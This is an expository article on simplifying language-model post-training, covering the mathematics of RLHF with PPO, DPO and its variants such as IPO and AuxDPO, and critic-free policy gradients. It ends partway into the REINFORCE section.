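# Simpler methods that replaced complex machinery in language-model post-training

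## What the original human-feedback pipeline contained

Post-training is all the training a language model receives after pretraining, the first phase, in which it learns to predict text. A pretrained model continues documents. Given a question, it may answer or add more questions, because web pages do both. Post-training makes the model useful to someone who wants an answer. Its best-known technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and an algorithm trains the model to give more answers like the ones they preferred. OpenAI used RLHF for ChatGPT in 2022, and other developers followed.

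Early RLHF kept four large networks in memory and trained two of them at once, using an algorithm that OpenAI had developed on simulated robots and Atari games. In 2023, researchers began simplifying this pipeline. Some dropped reinforcement learning, others kept it but dropped one of the networks, and others went back to plain imitation, training the model on its own best answers. In many tests, these simpler methods worked about as well. Whether a part can be removed depends on what problem it was meant to solve, and several of these parts addressed problems that are only mild in language models.

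### Three stages

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described the method that others copied. OpenAI built its InstructGPT models from pretrained versions of GPT-3 with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). About 40 contractors provided the human feedback.

The first stage was supervised fine-tuning. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the model trained on about 13,000 of these examples as it had trained on web text, by predicting each next token (a word or a fragment of one). The second stage used about 33,000 prompts. For each prompt, a contractor ranked between four and nine answers from the model. The team split each ranking into preference pairs, which each contain two answers to the same prompt and a label for the better one. Nine ranked answers give 36 pairs. The team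 then used these pairs to train a reward model, a network that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number.

The third stage needed no human labels. The model wrote 256,000 answers to 31,000 new prompts, the reward model scored each answer, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusted the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. In reinforcement learning terms, the model at this stage is the policy, a probability distribution over answers to a prompt.

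Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, and they preferred even the 1.3-billion-parameter version to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues reported that reinforcement learning for the largest model took 60 petaflop/s-days, under 2% of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3. Supervised fine-tuning took 4.9. The main burden was the number of networks that had to be held in memory and work together.

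### Turning comparisons into scores

Why not ask people for marks out of ten? Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, the OpenAI work on which InstructGPT drew, had found that people struggle to give consistent fine-grained marks, while comparisons proved almost as useful. But a reinforcement-learning algorithm wants a number for each answer. The bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a hidden score $r(x,y)$ and takes the probability of a preference to depend only on the gap between two scores:

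$$P(y_w \text{ preferred to } y_l \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

The gap between two answers' scores is the logarithm of the predicted odds that people prefer the higher-scoring one. Equal scores mean an even chance, a gap of 1 means about a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 about 88%. The reward model is trained to make the labels people gave as probable as possible, by minimising $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$ averaged over all pairs.

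The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding the same constant to the score of every answer to a prompt doesn't change the fit. Ouyang and colleagues therefore shifted the scores so that the contractors' own written answers averaged zero. The scores are also imprecise. In their tests, the reward model predicted the choices of the contractors it had learned from 72% of the time and those of other contractors 70% of the time, about as often as the contractors agreed with one another.

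### Reward minus a charge for drifting

An algorithm that pushes hard on a rough instrument finds its faults. The reward model has seen only answers of the kind the model used to write, and nothing guarantees sensible scores for strange text. Ziegler and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty from the reward, and the objective they arrived at has stayed at the centre of the field:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big)$$

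Here $\pi$ is the policy and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the reference model, a frozen copy of the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of $\log(\pi(y|x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x))$ over the policy's own answers. It is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as they part. For a single answer the effective reward is

$$R(x,y)=r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}$$

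Ziegler and colleagues gave three reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy's outputs varied, and it keeps them within the range where the reward model's scores are meaningful. In their tasks where people judged only the style of a passage, the penalty alone also had to keep the text coherent and on topic.

InstructGPT used a small coefficient, $\beta=0.02$, for the penalty on departing from the reference model. If training makes an answer 22,000 times as likely as it was under the reference model, the natural logarithm of that ratio is about 10, so the penalty is 0.2. By the Bradley-Terry formula, a reward lead of 0.2 corresponds to a preference of 55 to 45, so a slight improvement in reward can offset a large change in an answer's probability. The trained models also lost some skill on standard language benchmarks, and raising $\beta$ a hundredfold did not restore it. Ouyang and colleagues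 recovered most of it by mixing ordinary pretraining text into the reinforcement-learning updates, which added another component to an already complex pipeline.

### PPO and its clipped ratio

Policy-gradient methods such as PPO sample actions, measure the results, and make each action more likely in proportion to its advantage, meaning how much better it did than expected. For a language model, an action is a token.

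In its plain form the method takes one update from each batch of experience and throws the batch away. That is wasteful when experience means running a simulator. Yet repeated updates on the same batch tend to wreck the policy, because the data describe what the old policy did and the new one soon behaves differently. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015) dealt with this by capping the divergence between the old and new policy at every update, which required solving a constrained optimization problem each time. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, wanted the same stability from ordinary gradient steps. They wrote $\rho_t$ for the new probability of action $t$ divided by its probability when it was sampled, $\hat A_t$ for its estimated advantage, and maximised the average of

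$$\min\big(\rho_t\hat A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)$$

Take $\epsilon=0.2$ and a good token that had probability 0.10 when the model sampled it. The objective rewards raising that probability to 0.12 and gives nothing for going further. A bad token at 0.10 earns credit on the way down to 0.08 and none below. The minimum matters when an update has moved a probability in the wrong direction: the clipping then does not apply, and the gradient pulls the token back. (The old policy in this ratio is a snapshot from the start of the current batch. The reference model in the KL penalty is a different thing and never changes.)

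The evidence for clipping came from seven simulated robot tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. With no limit on updates, the average score was −0.39, lowered by one task in which a two-legged "half cheetah" did far worse than random. Clipping at 0.2 raised the average to 0.82, compared with 0.74 for the best setting of a KL penalty between successive policies. PPO was itself a simplification when it was introduced, and it required changing only a few lines of a basic policy-gradient program.

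InstructGPT kept PPO's clipping threshold of 0.2 but trained on each batch of 512 answers only once, in eight minibatches. It therefore did little of the reuse of old data that had made clipping necessary.

### The critic and the advantage

PPO needs an estimate of the advantage, and it uses the second trained network to help produce one. A robot that falls over at step 200 may have gone wrong at step 150 and done nothing wrong in between. Reinforcement-learning researchers call this the credit assignment problem. Ignoring it and crediting every action with all the reward that followed gives an estimate that is right on average but extremely noisy. The noise gets worse as episodes lengthen, because each action's effect is mixed up with the effects of all the others.

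The remedy is a critic, also known as a value model: a network $V$ that predicts the reward still to come from a given situation $s_t$. With a critic one can judge an action at once, by how much it changed the prediction:

$$\delta_t=r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$$

The discount $\gamma$ shrinks later rewards, and most work on text sets it to 1. This estimate has little noise, but it inherits every error of the critic. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, regarded such bias as the worse evil, since no amount of extra data removes it. They proposed a dial between the two extremes:

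$$\hat A_t=\delta_t+(\gamma\lambda)\,\delta_{t+1}+(\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2}+\dots$$

At $\lambda=0$ only the immediate change in the prediction counts. At $\lambda=1$ the intermediate predictions cancel, leaving the total reward that followed minus the critic's forecast, so the critic serves only as a baseline.

Changing $\lambda$ can reverse the sign of a token's advantage. Suppose the critic's forecasts before each token of a three-token answer are 0.5, 0.7 and 0.4, and the finished answer earns a reward of 1. The advantages are 0.2, −0.3 and 0.6 with $\lambda=0$, and 0.5, 0.3 and 0.6 with $\lambda=1$. The second token therefore counts as a mistake with $\lambda=0$ but a good choice with $\lambda=1$, and preferring the $\lambda=0$ result is justified only if the critic's forecasts are reliable.

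For walking robots, a critic was well worth training. The 2015 experiments taught simulated two-legged and four-legged bodies to run, and the two-legged ones needed only one to two weeks of simulated experience. The critic also added little computation. The policy in the 2017 robot tests had two hidden layers of 64 units, and a critic can be about the same size. A critic for a language model takes much more computation because it is another language model.

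### What is different about text

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on post-training, compares the standard reinforcement-learning problem with the RLHF problem, and the two differ on nearly every point.

Reward in games and robotics often arrives step by step. In RLHF, the reward model scores a finished answer, so every token before the last receives only its small share of the KL penalty. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argue in *Back to Basics* that because partial answers have no true reward, there is no point in modelling them, and the whole answer can be treated as a single action. But critics were invented to handle long delays between action and reward. Besta, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) write in *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* that PPO's critic divides credit among tokens more faithfully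 than methods without a critic can. Their view is stronger for longer answers, since a proof of several thousand tokens has many more places to go wrong than a two-sentence reply.

When a language model writes a reply, the next state is always the existing text plus the chosen token, so the only randomness comes from the model's own sampling. For a robot or a game character, the next state also depends on physics or on what opponents do. Returning to the prompt and trying again is easy, so one can estimate the prompt's expected reward by sampling several replies and averaging their rewards, without training a network to estimate it. This holds for a single reply to a single prompt. When a model runs programs or browses the web, the next state also depends on results it cannot predict.

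The simulated robots also began with random movements, and one bad update could undo whatever they had learned. A language model is already fluent when it enters the third stage, and it puts nearly all its probability on a handful of the tens of thousands of possible next tokens. Ahmadian and colleagues reason that this makes gradients less noisy and ruinous updates less likely than in the settings PPO was made for. If they are right, the clipping and the low-noise advantage estimates both guard against problems that are mostly absent at this stage.

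Working with text added one difficulty, because the reward in RLHF is a fitted estimate of what people like, unlike the score in an Atari game, which is the real score. Of the parts described so far, only the KL penalty addresses a problem that comes from RLHF itself.

### Counting the memory

*Efficient RLHF* (2023) lists the four networks that a PPO run needs at minimum: the policy, the reference model, the reward model, and the critic. The policy and reference model start as copies of the fine-tuned model, and the critic starts as a copy of the reward model. Training updates only the policy and the critic.

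Training a network takes far more memory than running it. Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019), in *ZeRO*, worked out the standard account for Adam, the usual optimizer, with 16-bit arithmetic. Each parameter needs 2 bytes for its value and 2 for its gradient. The optimizer keeps a more precise 4-byte copy of the value and two running averages of past gradients, 4 bytes each. That makes 16 bytes per trained parameter, a convention that *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) still follows. A frozen network needs only its values, at 2 bytes each. For four networks of 7 billion parameters the sum is:

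| Network | State | Bytes per parameter | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | trained | 16 | 112 GB |
| Critic | trained | 16 | 112 GB |
| Reference model | frozen | 2 | 14 GB |
| Reward model | frozen | 2 | 14 GB |
| Total | | | 252 GB |

Training the model with the original human-feedback pipeline takes 252 GB of memory, which requires four 80 GB processors. Supervised fine-tuning of the same model needs 112 GB. Removing the critic alone reduces the pipeline's memory use to 140 GB. This 44% saving is consistent with the "close to half" that the handbook *What Broke & Why* (2026) gives for such runs.

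The count leaves out activations, the intermediate results that a network stores while it trains. Their size depends on batch size and text length. For a model of 1.5 billion parameters, Rajbhandari and colleagues estimated 60 GB, or 8 GB if the program recomputes most of them when needed. Splitting the networks across many processors reduces the memory each one needs but not the total. *Efficient RLHF* did not attempt PPO on all of a model's weights, citing "extreme cost", and trained small added matrices instead.

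The example used four networks of equal size for simplicity. InstructGPT instead used a reward model and a critic of 6 billion parameters each with policies of every size, partly because reward models of 175 billion parameters trained less stably and partly to save computation. By the same rule, the critic took up 96 GB of the roughly 3,260 GB needed with the largest policy, about 3%, but nearly three quarters of the total with the smallest. The gain from removing a critic therefore depends on how large the critic would have been.

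### Four senses of "simpler"

A change counts as a simplification when it removes a part and the measured results don't get worse. "Simpler" can still mean shorter code with fewer settings to tune, less memory, less total computation, or better results, and a method can easily have one of these advantages without the others. PPO's code was clearly simpler than that of its rival ACER, but when Schulman and colleagues compared the two on 49 Atari games, the winner depended on the measure. PPO won 30 games to 18 on average score over the whole of training, which favours fast learners, while ACER won 28 to 19 on the score at the end of training.

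Replacing the critic with an average over several answers frees 112 GB of memory in the example above, but generating those answers adds sampling time, as Ahmadian and colleagues acknowledge. The added time may be significant, since generation takes up most of the clock time of a run, according to Besta and colleagues. However, keeping the critic roughly doubles the computation in the training step, and *What Broke & Why* points out that trainers were sampling several answers per prompt anyway. The added sampling time is greater for anyone who was not.

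A method can also be simpler in one sense but not in another within a single experiment. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Critic*, trained a critic on mathematics problems, froze it, and used it in place of the program that checks answers. Freezing reduces the critic's memory use from 16 bytes per parameter to 2. In a matched pair of runs on a 4-billion-parameter model, the version with the frozen critic used 264 GPU-hours against 327 for ordinary PPO and scored slightly higher on held-out competition problems (47.6% against 46.6%). But the critic came from an earlier PPO run of 800 steps, with about 560,000 machine-checked answers, which took far more than the 63 GPU-hours saved. Unless many later runs share that critic, the method saves memory but uses more computation in total. The code did not get shorter either. When the team used the critic's raw score as the reward,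 the policy's answers became 73% shorter within 100 steps and accuracy fell by 17 points, so they had to add a correction for length and a pass-fail threshold.

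## The mathematics of DPO: training on preferences without a reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on preference pairs with a single loss function, much as supervised fine-tuning trains it on examples. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) showed that under certain assumptions this loss has the same solution as fitting a reward model and then maximising its scores under a KL penalty. In the paper's tests, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as PPO. The derivation is short, and most later disputes concern its assumptions.

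### The best policy has a formula

For a single prompt, the RLHF objective is the average, over the policy's own answers, of the reward minus the KL penalty:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}\right]$$

Now build a new distribution. Multiply each answer's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, then divide by the total so that the results sum to one:

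$$\pi^*(y|x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Solving this definition for $r$ and substituting it into the objective gives

$$\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot|x)\big)$$

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is $\pi^*$. Rafailov and colleagues took this result from earlier work on reinforcement learning.

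Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, A and B. The reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, their rewards are 1 and 0, and $\beta=1$. The weights are $0.5\times e=1.359$ for A and 0.5 for B, so $Z=1.859$ and the best policy chooses A with probability 0.731 and B with probability 0.269. Its average reward is 0.731 and its KL penalty is 0.111, for a net value of 0.620. A policy that always chose A would have a reward of 1 but a penalty of 0.693, for a net value of 0.307.

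Nobody can compute $Z$ for a real language model, because the sum runs over every possible answer. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{470}$ different texts of 100 tokens. So the formula describes the best policy but gives no practical way to obtain it.

### The reward as a log-ratio

Rafailov and colleagues read the formula in the other direction. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the best policy:

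$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

In the example, the log-ratio is $\log(0.731/0.5)=0.380$ for A and $\log(0.269/0.5)=-0.620$ for B. Each is lower than the true reward by $\log Z=0.620$, so the difference between them is exactly 1, the same as the difference between the rewards.

The Bradley-Terry model uses only that difference. Since $Z$ depends on the prompt and not on the answer, it cancels when two answers to one prompt meet in a comparison:

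$$P(y_w \text{ preferred to } y_l\mid x)=\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)$$

The sum over $10^{470}$ texts no longer appears, and the remaining quantities are probabilities that a language model can compute for any given answer. Researchers call $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ the implicit reward.

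Rafailov and colleagues proved that every reward function is equivalent to one written in this log-ratio form. Two reward functions are equivalent if they differ only by an amount fixed for each prompt, because they then predict the same preferences and lead to the same best policy. Each set of equivalent functions contains exactly one with the log-ratio form, provided the reference model gives every answer some probability. The proof also assumes that the policy can be any distribution, but a real network cannot represent all of them.

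### The loss and its gradient

DPO uses the ordinary reward-model loss, with the implicit reward in place of a separate network's score:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)$$

averaged over all preference pairs. At the start the policy equals the reference model, both log-ratios are zero, and the loss is $\log 2=0.693$ for every pair. Take $\beta=0.1$, the default in the original experiments, and suppose training has moved the two-answer policy to 0.731 and 0.269, with A as the preferred answer. The log-ratios differ by 1, so the implicit rewards differ by 0.1. The policy then implies a 52.5% chance that people prefer A, and the loss is 0.644.

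The gradient gives the direction of each training step. Writing $\hat r$ for the implicit reward,

$$\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\beta\,\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_l)-\hat r(x,y_w)\big)\big[\nabla\log\pi(y_w|x)-\nabla\log\pi(y_l|x)\big]$$

The bracket raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The factor in front of it is the probability that the implicit reward currently assigns to the wrong order. It is 0.5 at the start, 0.88 when the rejected answer's reward is higher by 2, and 0.12 when the preferred answer's reward is higher by 2. Training therefore gives more weight to pairs in the wrong order and less to pairs that are clearly in the right order. Rafailov and colleagues found that the language model could degenerate without this factor.

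### What DPO removes and keeps

DPO removes the reward model, the critic and all sampling during training. It keeps the preference labels and the reference model. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the policy needs 112 GB of memory and the frozen reference model needs 14 GB. The total is 126 GB, half the 252 GB needed for the original pipeline.

Even the reference model doesn't have to stay in memory during training. In *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of the RLHF textbook, Lambert recommends computing its log-probabilities for the whole data set beforehand and storing them. Lambert says this halves peak memory, but by the byte count used here it saves only 14 GB, or 11%, because the reference model is frozen. Either way, DPO then needs the same amount of memory as supervised fine-tuning.

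The critic is also unnecessary for a mathematical reason. Rafailov and colleagues point out that $\beta\log Z(x)$ acts as a baseline. It measures the reward to expect from a prompt, and leaving it out makes policy gradients noisy. PPO approximates it with a critic, and some earlier teams used the score of a human-written answer. In DPO the term cancels, so it doesn't need to be approximated.

Removing sampling limits the data available for training. InstructGPT's reinforcement-learning stage needed no new human labels, whereas DPO learns only from labelled pairs, which stay the same while the policy changes.

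### What the equivalence assumes

DPO recovers the best policy if people's preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, the data cover the relevant answers, the language model can represent that policy, and training reaches it.

Bradley-Terry can fail even when people rank answers consistently. Suppose they prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time. Each preference implies a score gap of 1, so A must lead C by 2 and win 88% of their comparisons. If people prefer A to C only 73% of the time, no set of scores fits. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, measured this misfit by adding the log-odds around each triangle of answers. The sum is zero whenever Bradley-Terry holds, and here it is $1+1-1=1$. They proved that a larger network can approximate the best available scores more closely but cannot reduce the misfit.

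This objection applies equally to the original pipeline, because a reward model also gives each answer one score. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) proved in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that DPO and RLHF share the same best policy even when Bradley-Terry is wrong, as long as the reward-model loss has a finite minimum.

DPO and PPO do differ when the preference data cover the possible answers poorly. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) analyzes single training steps and finds that DPO raises an answer's probability when the answer wins more often in the data than the current policy implies, and lowers it when the answer wins less often. An answer that never appears in the data provides no signal. If there are three possible answers and the data compare only A and B, the loss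 determines the ratio of A's probability to B's but not the probability of C. PPO would eventually sample C, and the reward model would score it, though perhaps inaccurately.

### When the preferred answer becomes less likely

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between two log-ratios. Suppose training lowers the log-probability of the preferred answer by 5 and that of the rejected answer by 25. The gap grows from 0 to 20, so at $\beta=0.1$ the loss drops from 0.693 to 0.127. Yet the preferred answer has become about 150 times less likely, an effect researchers call likelihood displacement.

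Lowering the preferred answer's probability can be correct. Under the closed-form solution, an answer should gain probability only if its reward exceeds $\beta\log Z$, which is roughly the level of reward the reference model's answers already get. When both answers in a pair fall below that threshold, the optimal policy lowers the probability of both. Whether training helps then depends on which other answers gain probability, and the DPO loss gives little control over that.

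In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) studied the simplest possible case, using DPO to train models on one prompt at a time with single-token answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No" lowered the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to 0.03, but this was harmless because the probability moved to variants such as lowercase "yes".

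Their explanation is based on how a language model chooses tokens. The network turns the text so far into a vector, and each token also has a vector. A token is more likely when its vector lines up better with the text's. Raising the probability of "No" while lowering that of "Never" moves the text's vector along the difference between the two token vectors. Whatever "No" and "Never" share cancels out, and the remainder may point towards an unrelated or opposite word. Displacement should therefore be worst for pairs of similar answers.

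The effect also appeared in safety training. Razin and colleagues used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, with refusals as the preferred answers, but its refusal rate on a standard test fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. They prevented the drop by removing the pairs whose two answers were most similar, as measured from the model's internal vectors.

Other researchers focus more on how DPO lowers the probability of rejected answers. Lowering one answer's probability must raise the total probability of the others, and most of the gain can go to answers the model already favours. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports this pattern in a 410-million-parameter model, where probability shifted to high-confidence outputs while both answers in the pair became less likely. Mathematics is especially vulnerable because few answers to a problem are correct, so any probability a correct answer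 loses will usually go to a wrong one. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) lists four earlier papers that found DPO tends to worsen performance in mathematics and reasoning.

The most common fix adds an imitation term to the loss, which rewards the model for keeping the preferred answer likely. The evidence for it is mixed. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) used such a term, and the implicit reward of preferred answers stayed within about 0.07 of zero while that of rejected answers fell to −14.2, but the paper included no run without the term for comparison. In *ECHO* (2026), an imitation term did not prevent the model's vocabulary from collapsing. Razin and colleagues found that filtering the data protected refusals better than the extra term did.

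Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, trace the problem to the derivation. They proved that the same DPO loss also follows from an objective whose penalty covers only the answers in the data set. If $t$ is the ratio of an answer's probability to its probability under the reference model, the answer's contribution to the KL penalty is proportional to $t\log t$, which is lowest at $t=1/e$, or 0.37. A penalty over all answers can't be reduced by lowering every probability, because the probabilities must sum to one, but a penalty over only the two answers in a pair can be reduced by lowering both toward $t=1/e$. If some answer outside the data has a reward at least as high as theirs, the best policy under this weaker objective cuts both answers to 37% of their reference probability or less.

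Pipano and colleagues replace $t\log t$ with $(\log t)^2/2$, which is lowest at $t=1$. The resulting loss, SquaredPO, restrains an answer more strongly as its probability falls. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, trained to summarise Reddit posts, SquaredPO reduced displacement and performed about as well as DPO. The gain in quality was modest despite the clear rationale for the change, which fits the view that some displacement does no harm.

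### Near-certain preferences and IPO

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues raised a different objection. If everyone prefers A to B, Bradley-Terry requires an infinite gap between the two rewards. The KL penalty then has no effect, and the best policy never chooses B, however large $\beta$ is.

People rarely agree unanimously on which of two responses is better, but a small sample of labels often makes it look as if they do. If 80% of people prefer response A and three people chosen at random label the pair, all three will choose A about half the time, and with only one label per pair, every preference looks unanimous.

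In theory, reward scores in the original pipeline can also become infinite. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that in practice developers regularise the reward model and it underfits, so its scores stay finite and the KL penalty still works. DPO loses this protection because it does not train a separate reward model.

Their alternative, identity preference optimization (IPO), maximises the probability of beating a typical answer instead of the log-odds. A probability cannot exceed 1, so the penalty always counts for something. The loss becomes a squared error:

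$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}}=\left(\log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)}-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

DPO's loss always falls as the gap widens, whereas IPO's loss has a target gap of $1/(2\beta)$ and penalises overshooting it. If two answers are initially equally likely and the preference for A is unanimous, IPO's best policy chooses A with probability 0.622 at $\beta=1$ and 0.512 at $\beta=10$, while DPO's best policy chooses A every time at both values of $\beta$.

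Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues confirmed the contrast only in experiments on toy problems with three or four answers and no language model. After 18,000 training steps, DPO settled on a single answer at every penalty strength when that answer had won all its comparisons. It also drove the probability of any answer that had never won to zero. Such answers are common when most answers appear only once in the data. A real DPO run is shorter and fits many pairs with shared weights, so it may stop far from these extremes. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues accept that stopping early helps.

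Overfitting does occur in practice, though. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), an overview of the theory, cites evidence that DPO over-optimises in the same pattern as RLHF, sometimes before finishing one pass through the data. Dropping the reward model does not stop a policy from exploiting reward errors, because DPO's implicit reward is also fitted to data.

Likelihood displacement can still occur with IPO, although the overview lists IPO among the remedies. Its loss still depends only on a gap, and Razin and colleagues saw similar displacement when they trained with it. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) points out that a fixed target can also leave a pair in the wrong order. At $\beta=0.1$ the target is 5. If the reference model's log-probability for the rejected answer is 8 higher than for the preferred one, a perfect IPO fit leaves the rejected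 answer ahead by 3. This is partly a result of restraining the model at all, since a strong enough KL penalty has the same effect in RLHF.

### When the policy cannot represent the optimum

The closed-form solution assumes a policy that can adjust every answer's probability separately. A real network has far fewer parameters than there are possible answers, so changing one answer's probability also changes others. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that this can make DPO harmful even with unlimited clean data and perfect optimisation.

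In one example, three answers, A, B and C, have rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has one parameter, $\theta$, and gives the answers probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1, so raising A's probability lowers B's. The reference model gives all three equal probability, and nearly all the comparisons in the data are between A and C. DPO fits those comparisons by raising $\theta$, which reaches 0.5 at $\beta=2$. A then has a probability of 0.51 and C has 0.31, while B, the best answer, has dropped from 0.33 to 0.19. The average reward falls from 2 to 1.88. If most comparisons had been between A and B, DPO would have lowered $\theta$ and raised the average reward. Two-stage RLHF with an accurate reward model lowers $\theta$ in both cases, because it maximises the reward of the answers the policy produces.

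The reference model in this example gives each answer a one-in-three chance, so broad coverage alone does not protect DPO, and the proportions of the comparisons also matter.

Gopalan and colleagues' fix, AuxDPO, adds a trainable number for each answer in the data. These numbers account for the part of the reward that the policy cannot represent, and a constraint limits them to that part. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on general preference data and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. Accuracy was 25.4% before training, 27.1% after DPO, 31.7% after IPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO, a large gain, though one reported by the method's own inventors.

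*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) compared RLHF and DPO under perfect optimisation. RLHF matches or beats DPO when the reward model can represent people's preferences but the policy cannot represent the best behaviour. When only the reward model falls short, DPO matches or beats RLHF, because RLHF loses information when it trains the reward model. InstructGPT's reward model was far smaller than its largest policy, so the reward model could plausibly have fallen short. But judging an answer may be easier than writing one, which would favour RLHF.

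Some developers use online DPO, which samples fresh answers from the current policy and labels them during training. This restores the sampling that DPO removed and improves coverage. Shi and colleagues proved that online DPO can beat both RLHF and ordinary DPO when the policy and the reward model have matching limitations, but it cannot close the gap with RLHF when only the policy is too weak.

RLHF can have another advantage when data is limited. Shi and colleagues constructed a task in which the reward depends on only $k$ of $d$ features. With $n$ samples, DPO's error is at least of order $d/n$, while a reward model that exploits the sparsity can achieve roughly $k\log d/n$. If 10 of 10,000 features matter, these error rates differ by a factor of about 100, ignoring constants. The result depends on a reward-model estimator designed to find the few relevant features, and ordinary reward-model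 training does not use one.

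## The mathematics of policy gradients without a critic: REINFORCE, RLOO and GRPO

DPO drops sampling, the reward model and the critic, while another family of methods keeps reinforcement learning and drops only the critic. In these methods, the model still writes answers during training and a reward model or automatic checker still scores them, but the average score of a handful of sampled answers replaces the critic's estimate, so there is no second network to train. The oldest of these methods, REINFORCE, dates from 1992, and RLOO and GRPO each add only a little algebra to it.

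### The REINFORCE gradient

For one prompt, the aim is to raise the average reward of the policy's answers, $J=\sum_y\pi(y|x)R(x,y)$. The gradient of $J$ is $\sum_y R(x,y)\nabla\pi(y|x)$, a sum over every possible text, which is as hopeless to compute as the $Z$ in the derivation of DPO. Sampling from the policy can estimate a sum only if the policy's own probabilities weight its terms, and here they don't. The identity $\nabla\pi=\pi\,\nabla\log\pi$ puts the missing weights back:

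$$\nabla J=\sum_y\pi(y|x)\,R(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y|x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[R(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y|x)\big]$$

A trainer can therefore sample an answer, score it, and move the parameters towards making that answer more likely, by an amount proportional to the score. Nobody has to differentiate the reward, so a program that returns 1 or 0 is enough. (If $R$ includes the KL penalty, it changes with the policy too, but that contribution averages to zero.)

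Ronald Williams, who published REINFORCE, explained the name as an acronym for "REward Increment = Nonnegative Factor × Offset Reinforcement × Characteristic Eligibility". Lambert suspects that the name came before the phrase. The three factors are the learning rate, the reward minus a baseline, and $\nabla\log\pi$.

### Subtracting a baseline

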